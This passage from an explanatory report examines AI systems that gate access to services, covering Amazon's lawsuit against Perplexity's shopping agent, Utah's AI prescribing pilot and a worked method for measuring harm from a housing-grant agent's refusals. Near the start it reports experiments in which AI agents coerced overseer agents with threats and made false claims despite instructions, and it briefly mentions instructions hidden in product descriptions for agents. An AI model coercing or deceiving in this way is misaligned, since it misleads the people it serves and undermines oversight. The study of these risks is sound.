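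This was direct coercion, with threats and penalties, so it fits the standard philosophical accounts much better than Marta's case does. The requesting agent could coerce the overseer only because the researchers gave it unusual powers. Some of its tools caused practical problems for the overseer, and others put a named person's money or reputation at greater risk. In the code review, for example, the agent could record the overseer's review as an obstacle to releasing the software. The overseer saw the consequences in system alerts, so it had reason to take threats seriously. Smith and colleagues say this setup assumes badly designed oversight, which they don't consider especially realistic where the stakes are high. An agent that applies for a job on Ray's behalf would normally have no way to punish the employer's agent.

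The overseers also resisted threats fairly well. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually said the threat did not affect their decision. They never gave a threat as the reason in their approval messages, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

Deception is a bigger concern for systems that control access. If a false claim can turn a rejection into an approval, people whose agents lie will be approved more often, and honest applicants may lose places to them when places are limited. An agent may also lie without its user knowing. Smith and colleagues told the persuading agents not to make things up, but 57% of those conversations still contained a false claim. Ray's agent might invent a forklift certificate for him, and he wouldn't find out until his first day at work.

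Pressure can also leave both parties worse off. In another setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent told to coerce got its preferred time in about 54% of runs, but about 45% ended with no meeting. Someone who needs a doctor's appointment could be worse off with a pushy agent than with no agent. These results come from simulated tasks, and nobody knows how often deployed agents behave this way.

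### Who has a capable agent?

As more people use AI agents, those who can't get a good one may find services harder to reach. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether someone has an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. These advantages can reinforce each other, as when a company uses thousands of excellent agents to negotiate with customers who each have one mediocre agent or none. The paper cites studies in which more capable agents consistently got the better deal when negotiating with weaker ones.

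Agents could also help the people who struggle most with bureaucracy. An agent with access to payroll records could have filed the monthly work reports that Arkansas required for Medicaid. Agents could write appeals for patients in private Medicare plans, few of whom appeal denials even though most who do are successful.

But if only some people have agents that write appeals, everyone else may have to wait longer. Suppose an office can decide 100 appeals a week and receives 80. If agents raise the number received to 200, the backlog grows by 100 every week. After four weeks, a person who writes her own appeal has to wait four weeks for a decision that would previously have taken days. For someone like Marta, who has four days of tablets left, the delay could be dangerous. The office could hire more staff or automate its decisions, but automation might cause new mistakes.

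Sharp and colleagues suggest public agents that fill in forms and claim benefits for anyone entitled to them. They also note that falling costs could make a "good enough" agent widely available, even if richer people have better ones. Their analysis is conceptual and contains no data on who gains or loses. An agent's usefulness also depends on which websites it can enter, so banks, cloud companies and large shops have control over what other companies' agents can do.

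### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The best-known conflict over such control involves Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. The browser's assistant can shop for the user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

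Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. This gave shoppers a way around Amazon's restriction. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

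Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* adds that Amazon alleged privacy vulnerabilities and a worse shopping experience. Amazon also said it had to filter out AI-generated traffic before charging advertisers, who don't want to pay for ads that no human saw.

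The security concern is reasonable. An agent inside a customer's account may be able to see her address and spend her money, and a seller could hide instructions for it in a product description. A shop can't easily watch for such problems if it doesn't know which visitors are agents. But Amazon also earns money when shoppers look at its advertisements, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product threatens that income. If platforms had a legal right to exclude any agent they call unsafe, they could also use it to exclude safe agents that reduce their income.

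In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon. The federal appeals court for the western United States lifted the order on 4 August. It reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person, and that the assistant is a tool, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court also wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September it rejected another request from Amazon and left the ruling in place.

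The decision doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. Perplexity won partly because its servers never contacted Amazon directly, and a court might rule differently on an agent that runs on a company's own servers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage stating that the judges "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

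The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users, since the court decided that they are the ones entering the site. If Amazon enforced its terms by closing customers' accounts, a shopper could lose far more than the help of an agent. Goldman says that websites need to defend themselves against attacks but tend to claim more power than they need, and that ordinary people can't check the terms of every site they visit.

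Nobody has published data on what shoppers do when a site blocks their agent. Some shoppers probably finish the purchase themselves or go to another shop, and neither does much harm when they only want a phone charger. The harm would be greater if a pharmacy or a benefits office blocked the only tool that lets someone use its website.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

An agent can also give people access they would otherwise have to wait for. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October and lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, but a new prescription requires the system to decide whether a patient should start treatment.

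The state limits the harm a mistake could do. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

This is nearly the opposite of Marta's clinic, where refusal was the default. In Utah, the AI can approve treatment itself once the early checks are over, and a patient it turns away can still see a doctor. Someone who lives far from a clinic or can't take time off work may get treatment sooner, and a doctor may have more time for serious cases.

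The early checks can't rule out rare mistakes. If the AI made a serious error with one patient in 100, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients (0.99¹⁰⁰). That risk is tolerable for a skin cream but not for opioids. The pilot is also only two months old, so it's too early to say whether patients are better off. If the weekly sample contains only prescriptions that the AI issued, physicians won't find out about patients it wrongly turned away, or what those patients used instead.

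## How to test and redesign a system that controls access

A gatekeeper can find out whether its refusals do more good than harm, but it has to plan for this before launch, because afterwards there may be nobody left to compare refused people with. The procedure has six steps:

1. Ask people the gate is likely to refuse what they would do, and list every fallback they mention.
2. Set a low and a high value for the share of people who take each fallback and for the harm it does.
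3. Calculate the break-even harm ratio, and check whether the estimates fall on both sides of it.
4. Launch in stages, with a comparison group.
5. Follow refused people in outside records for long enough to see the harm.
6. Decide before launch which result will change or stop the gate, and what will replace it.

### An agent that screens housing grants

A hypothetical city gives $2,000 grants to tenants who are about to lose their homes. Each year 2,500 households apply, but the city can pay only 1,500. It used to pay whoever applied first, and the money ran out every summer. Now it wants an AI agent to read the applications, bank statements and landlords' letters, and to refuse the 1,000 households it predicts will manage without help.

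Grants of this size can prevent homelessness. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports a randomised trial in California in which offering temporary help averaging nearly $2,000 cut homelessness by 3.8 percentage points, from a base rate of 4.1%. Suppose a similar trial in the invented city found that 100 grants save about four homes. Each refusal then does some good, because the money goes to another household. If the city instead pays 100 applicants whom the agent would refuse, about four other households lose their homes. That number is h₀ in the net-effect formula.

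To list the fallbacks, the city interviews tenants it turned away in past summers. Most cut their spending or persuaded their landlords to wait. Some appealed or applied again. Others borrowed at a ruinous interest rate, as Ray did when a benefits office confused him with another man. Two women moved back in with violent former partners. The city hadn't considered this risk, and housing records would list both women as safely housed, so it adds a question about safety to its follow-up calls.

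Interviews like these are better for discovering fallbacks than for estimating how common they are. The interviews also achieve little if the answers can't change the plan. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates about Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council persuaded the city to drop variables such as age, but when the council asked the city to end the experiment, the city went ahead with it.

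### Finding the number that matters

The invented city now sets a range for each input. The last column shows the net effect, in homes saved per 100 refusals, when one input moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Net effect, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes saved by 100 grants to other households | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | +0.15 to +1.05 |
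| Refused people who get the grant anyway, by appealing or reapplying | 5% | 10% | 15% | +0.75 to +0.45 |
| Refused people who take a high-interest loan | 25% | 30% | 35% | +0.95 to +0.25 |
| Borrowers who lose their home but would have kept it with the grant | 4% | 8% | 16% | **+1.8 to −1.8** |
| Everyone else who loses their home for lack of the grant | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | +0.9 to +0.3 |

With the central values, 100 refusals save a net 4 − (0.10 × 4 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.60 × 1) = 0.6 homes. People who get the grant anyway count at the full rate of 4 per 100, because their grants leave less money for others.

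The gate breaks even when 10% of borrowers lose their homes. Since h₀ is 4%, the break-even harm ratio is 2.5. The city's low estimate for borrowers gives a ratio of 1 and its high estimate gives 4, so the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. Over a year with 1,000 refusals, the agent would prevent the loss of 18 homes in one case and cause the loss of 18 in the other.

No other input can reverse the decision by itself, although several could if they all turned out badly. The city therefore needs to know how many refused people lose their homes because they didn't get the grant, and shouldn't spend much on counting appeals or working out exactly how many people borrow.

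### Launching with a comparison group

For the first few months, the agent only makes recommendations, which staff compare with their own decisions. Amsterdam did this too, with a caseworker reviewing the same applications as Smart Check. This stage can catch software faults and obvious mistakes, but it can't show how refusals affect people.

Next, the city holds a lottery among the applicants the agent would refuse. Over 18 months, 1,000 of them are refused and 500 get the grant anyway. The lottery excludes legally ineligible people, because the city can't pay them, and people in immediate danger, because it shouldn't refuse them. The California trial also covered only households at intermediate risk. According to LEO, the University of Notre Dame research lab behind the trial, households at the highest risk automatically qualified for the money and those at the lowest risk were not considered.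 The results from both the trial and the invented city apply only to people like those who entered the lotteries.

A lottery is easier to defend when there isn't enough money for everyone. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at high risk of homelessness and offer them help. It has more candidates than places, so it chooses at random whom to contact, according to California Policy Lab (2024). The trial began in February 2023, and the lab expected to be able to analyse the outcomes in 2027. California Policy Lab's *HPU Early Outcomes Report* (2025) found that people who enrolled before the trial did better on several measures. But people who accept help may differ from those who don't, and the report warned that its methods were too limited to replace the trial.

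The hypothetical city tracks both groups through shelter and eviction records for a year, because a borrower may keep up with the rent until they can no longer afford the loan repayments. The comparison captures every fallback that leads to someone losing their home, even if nobody admits to borrowing.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

On the city's figures, the refusals do more harm than good if the share of households that lose their homes is more than 3.6 percentage points higher in the refused group than in the comparison group. That threshold is the 4 homes saved elsewhere per 100 refusals, minus 0.4 for the refused people who get the grant anyway. The gap would be 1.8 points under the low estimate for borrowers and 5.4 under the high estimate. With groups of this size, the margin of error would be about 1 to 1.5 points, small enough to tell the two estimates apart.

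The city commits in writing to end automatic refusals if the gap exceeds 3.6 points. As an emergency limit, it will also pause the agent without waiting for the full results if 20 of the first 300 refused households, nearly twice the break-even number, lose their homes.

A city can stop using a system that fails its tests, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The city tested whether the model treated groups fairly and whether it beat human caseworkers. After nearly 1,600 applications the model had failed both tests, and the city ended the pilot in November 2023. But neither test covered what happened to people after the model flagged them. The city also went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A stopping rule should therefore specify what will replace the system and require testing that too.

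### Design changes and the fallbacks they affect

If the test result is bad, the city can change what happens to people before or after a refusal without scrapping the agent.

| Change | Fallback it affects | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Human review in place of refusal | All of them, since fewer people are wrongly refused | A caseworker rings the landlord before anyone is refused |
| Partial access | Substitution | The city pays $500 of the most urgent arrears |
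| Referral to a safer source | Substitution | Staff book an appointment with a credit union |
| Access while an appeal is pending | Waiting | The city guarantees the rent until it decides the appeal |
| Reasons the person can act on | Giving up, waiting | "Your landlord's letter has no date" |
| An independent second route | Giving up, circumvention | A charity can award some grants without seeing the agent's decision |

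Referral could be the cheapest change. In the bad case, 16% of borrowers lose their homes. If half of the borrowers went instead to a credit union where only 4% lost their homes, the average would fall to 10% and the gate would break even. This works only if the credit union will lend to these tenants, so the city should check how many get a loan. Partial access, such as a smaller grant or a chatbot's safe partial answer, can have a similar effect. But giving $500 to each of 1,000 refused households would use up the money for 250 full grants.

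In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. The ruling protects people who already receive a benefit, so it wouldn't help Ray, who was making a new claim. A gatekeeper could also give new applicants temporary help while they appeal, but it would have to decide whether those who lose must repay it. If they must, the people most afraid of debt may not appeal.

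A useful reason identifies something the person can change. Researchers call this *actionable recourse* in work reviewed in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026). A tenant can't act on "Your risk score was 31", but a tenant who is told that a letter is undated can fix it with one phone call. Specific reasons can also help dishonest applicants, so the city might explain missing documents fully but say less about how it detects forged ones.

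Ji also argues that when a decision made with AI goes wrong, somebody should acknowledge the alternatives it closed off and repair the damage. If a tenant wins an appeal after three months, the original $2,000 may no longer be enough, and repairing the damage could also mean paying off the expensive loan.

A second route helps little if the charity uses the same agent, or the same bank data with the same error in it.

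### Most refusals never reach an appeal

Patients in private Medicare plans rarely appeal refusals, but they win most of the appeals they make. Appeals changed the outcome of about nine in every 100 refusals, based on figures in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The high success rate doesn't mean that most refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some may have won by sending a missing document.

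The design of an appeals process seems to affect how often refusals are overturned. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, among the largest insurers in 2025, private Medicare plans overturned 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% for Medicaid plans and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a private Medicare plan upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. Federal inspectors have suggested that this makes the plans check appeals more carefully. Automatic review can't be the whole explanation, because Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed refusals in its Medicare plans and Kaiser Permanente only 40%, although both faced the same review.

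A gatekeeper can learn more by sending a random sample of refusals through the appeal process when nobody has appealed. If the invented city re-examines 100 of them and finds that 25 deserved a grant, it can estimate what share of its refusals were wrong without relying on who had the time and confidence to complain.

### Reviewers who approve the machine's decision

Like the hiring experiment with a simulated AI, a study of professionals gives reason to doubt that human reviewers catch mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, some fair and some biased. The professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but no more often when it was biased. They followed it in 55% of cases either way.

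Evidence from courts is more encouraging about human independence. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI and judicial decisions, found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. It also describes a field trial with 1,891 cases in which the system had no detectable effect, and other research in which judges used recommendations less over time. However, judges who ignore a score to avoid copying its errors also lose any benefit it could provide.

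Both findings can be right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Judges are used to defending their decisions in public. A caseworker with forty files to clear by Friday is less able to question the software's output, especially if disagreeing with it takes longer than agreeing.

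Some systems make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for action. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, caseworkers have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and they have more time to change their minds about a rejection. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts may be accurate, because caseworkers can be free to reject a recommendation and still find it easier to accept it.

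*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers can limit reviewers' workload and audit a sample of the cases where they agreed with the machine. If a caseworker spent half an hour on each of the housing agent's 1,000 refusals a year, the reviews would take 500 hours, less than a third of the caseworker's time. That seems reasonable when a mistake can leave somebody without a home. These reviews would also fit DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by four British regulators that recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must get human approval.

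The city can test its reviewers. It could take 40 old applications that an expert panel agreed deserved a grant, label them as refusals and mix them in with the week's cases. If reviewers let 30 of the refusals stand, they are catching only one wrongful refusal in four. The reviews of opioid patients at veterans' hospitals suggest that staff would do better to work out what the person needs than to judge whether the software was right.

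### Does the law require anyone to count outside harm?

None of the main European and American rules explicitly requires a gatekeeper to find out what happened to the people it refused. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its *Article 27* (AI Act Service Desk) requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups "likely to be affected by its use" and the "specific risks of harm" to them, and plan what to do if that harm occurs, including how to handle complaints.

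A tenant who loses her home after a refusal is plainly affected by the system's use, so a careful assessment should cover her. But the article requires the organisation only to predict such effects, not to do a follow-up study. The organisation must update the assessment if it considers that something has changed, but it may never discover the change if it doesn't look. It is even easier to leave out other people whom the refused person harms.

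The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives housing and social services as examples of public services, so the duty could cover a charity that runs a grant scheme. It usually doesn't cover ordinary private employers or chatbot developers.

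The duty also hasn't taken effect yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as benefits, credit and hiring. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A European city that launched the housing agent today could run it for more than three years before the Act required an assessment.

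The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning" of their services, including risks from content moderation. These arguably include the risk that Kyle, once banned, will abuse people on another network. But the Act doesn't mention users who leave, and a platform can write a full assessment without tracing any of them. The network Kyle joins may also be too small for the requirement to apply.

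EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include explicit consent, but even then the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder to avoid the rule by having a clerk sign off the result. But the right concerns how the decision was made, not what the person does afterwards. Organisations must also assess high-risk data processing in advance. They could consider the consequences of refusals in that assessment, but the law doesn't tell them to measure them.

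An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate, although officials can waive these requirements. The memorandum doesn't cover a state benefits office, a private clinic or a chatbot company acting for itself. An agency can comply without checking whether the people it refused ended up worse off.

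Adding such a duty wouldn't require a new kind of law. Article 27 already requires a list of specific risks, and regulators could also ask for the likely fallbacks, the break-even ratio and a date for checking the prediction. Paz goes further and recommends simulating how people and organisations will adapt before a rule takes effect. Simulations could reveal an overlooked fallback, but they can't replace outcome data, because their results depend on what the designers assume people will do.

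### Privacy, cost and misuse

Tracking people after they are refused can harm them. A tenant may not want the city to know that she went to a shelter, and a patient may fear the police if a clinic learns that he bought drugs. The gatekeeper doesn't need to know either fact, because a separate research body can link the records, remove names and report only group totals, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone. In the California trial, the people studied had agreed to take part. Requiring consent can bias the results, because people who decline may fare differently, but a gatekeeper can use the records it already has to compare them with those who agree.

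This doesn't work for anonymous chatbot users. To find out whether Ines took the pill, a developer would have to identify her and look up her medical records, which would be a worse intrusion than most refusals. Volunteer panels, like those that tracked visits to pornography sites, are a partial substitute. But few people will volunteer to have their questions about illegal drugs linked to hospital records, and there may be no acceptable way to measure some of these harms.

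The burden of tracing harm depends on the gate. Much of the housing study would use records that the city or county already keeps. Its main drawback is that the 500 grants in the comparison group would otherwise go to other households. If the agent's refusals are as beneficial as the low estimate for borrowers implies, nine other households lose their homes because of those grants. If the refusals are as harmful as the high estimate implies, the grants save nine homes, and the study prevents the loss of another 18 for each year the agent would otherwise have kept running. A city that is already confident the agent works has less reason to take that risk.

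A single clinic may refuse too few patients to learn anything from its own results. The company that sells the software could pool the results from hundreds of clinics, and regulators could make that a condition of sale. For a gate that refuses people something trivial, the rough calculation is enough. A study would waste money if even the pessimistic estimates leave the gate well short of break-even.

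Companies could also cite displaced harm to oppose any restriction, as when a platform claims that removing abusive users only sends them somewhere worse. The procedure makes that claim testable by requiring the company to estimate how many banned users move and how much more harm they do there. Regulators can require it to publish its estimates before seeing the results, and to explain why a referral, a partial restriction or a rule covering its competitors wouldn't work.

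The company will still know more about its users than the regulator does, and it can choose which studies to pay for. Independent researchers need access to its data to check its figures. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, but that data covers only what happens on the platform. When neither the company nor the regulator has good evidence, the regulator has to decide under uncertainty. It shouldn't drop a restriction that prevents a well-documented harm because the company claims the restriction causes harm elsewhere, if nobody has tried to measure that harm.
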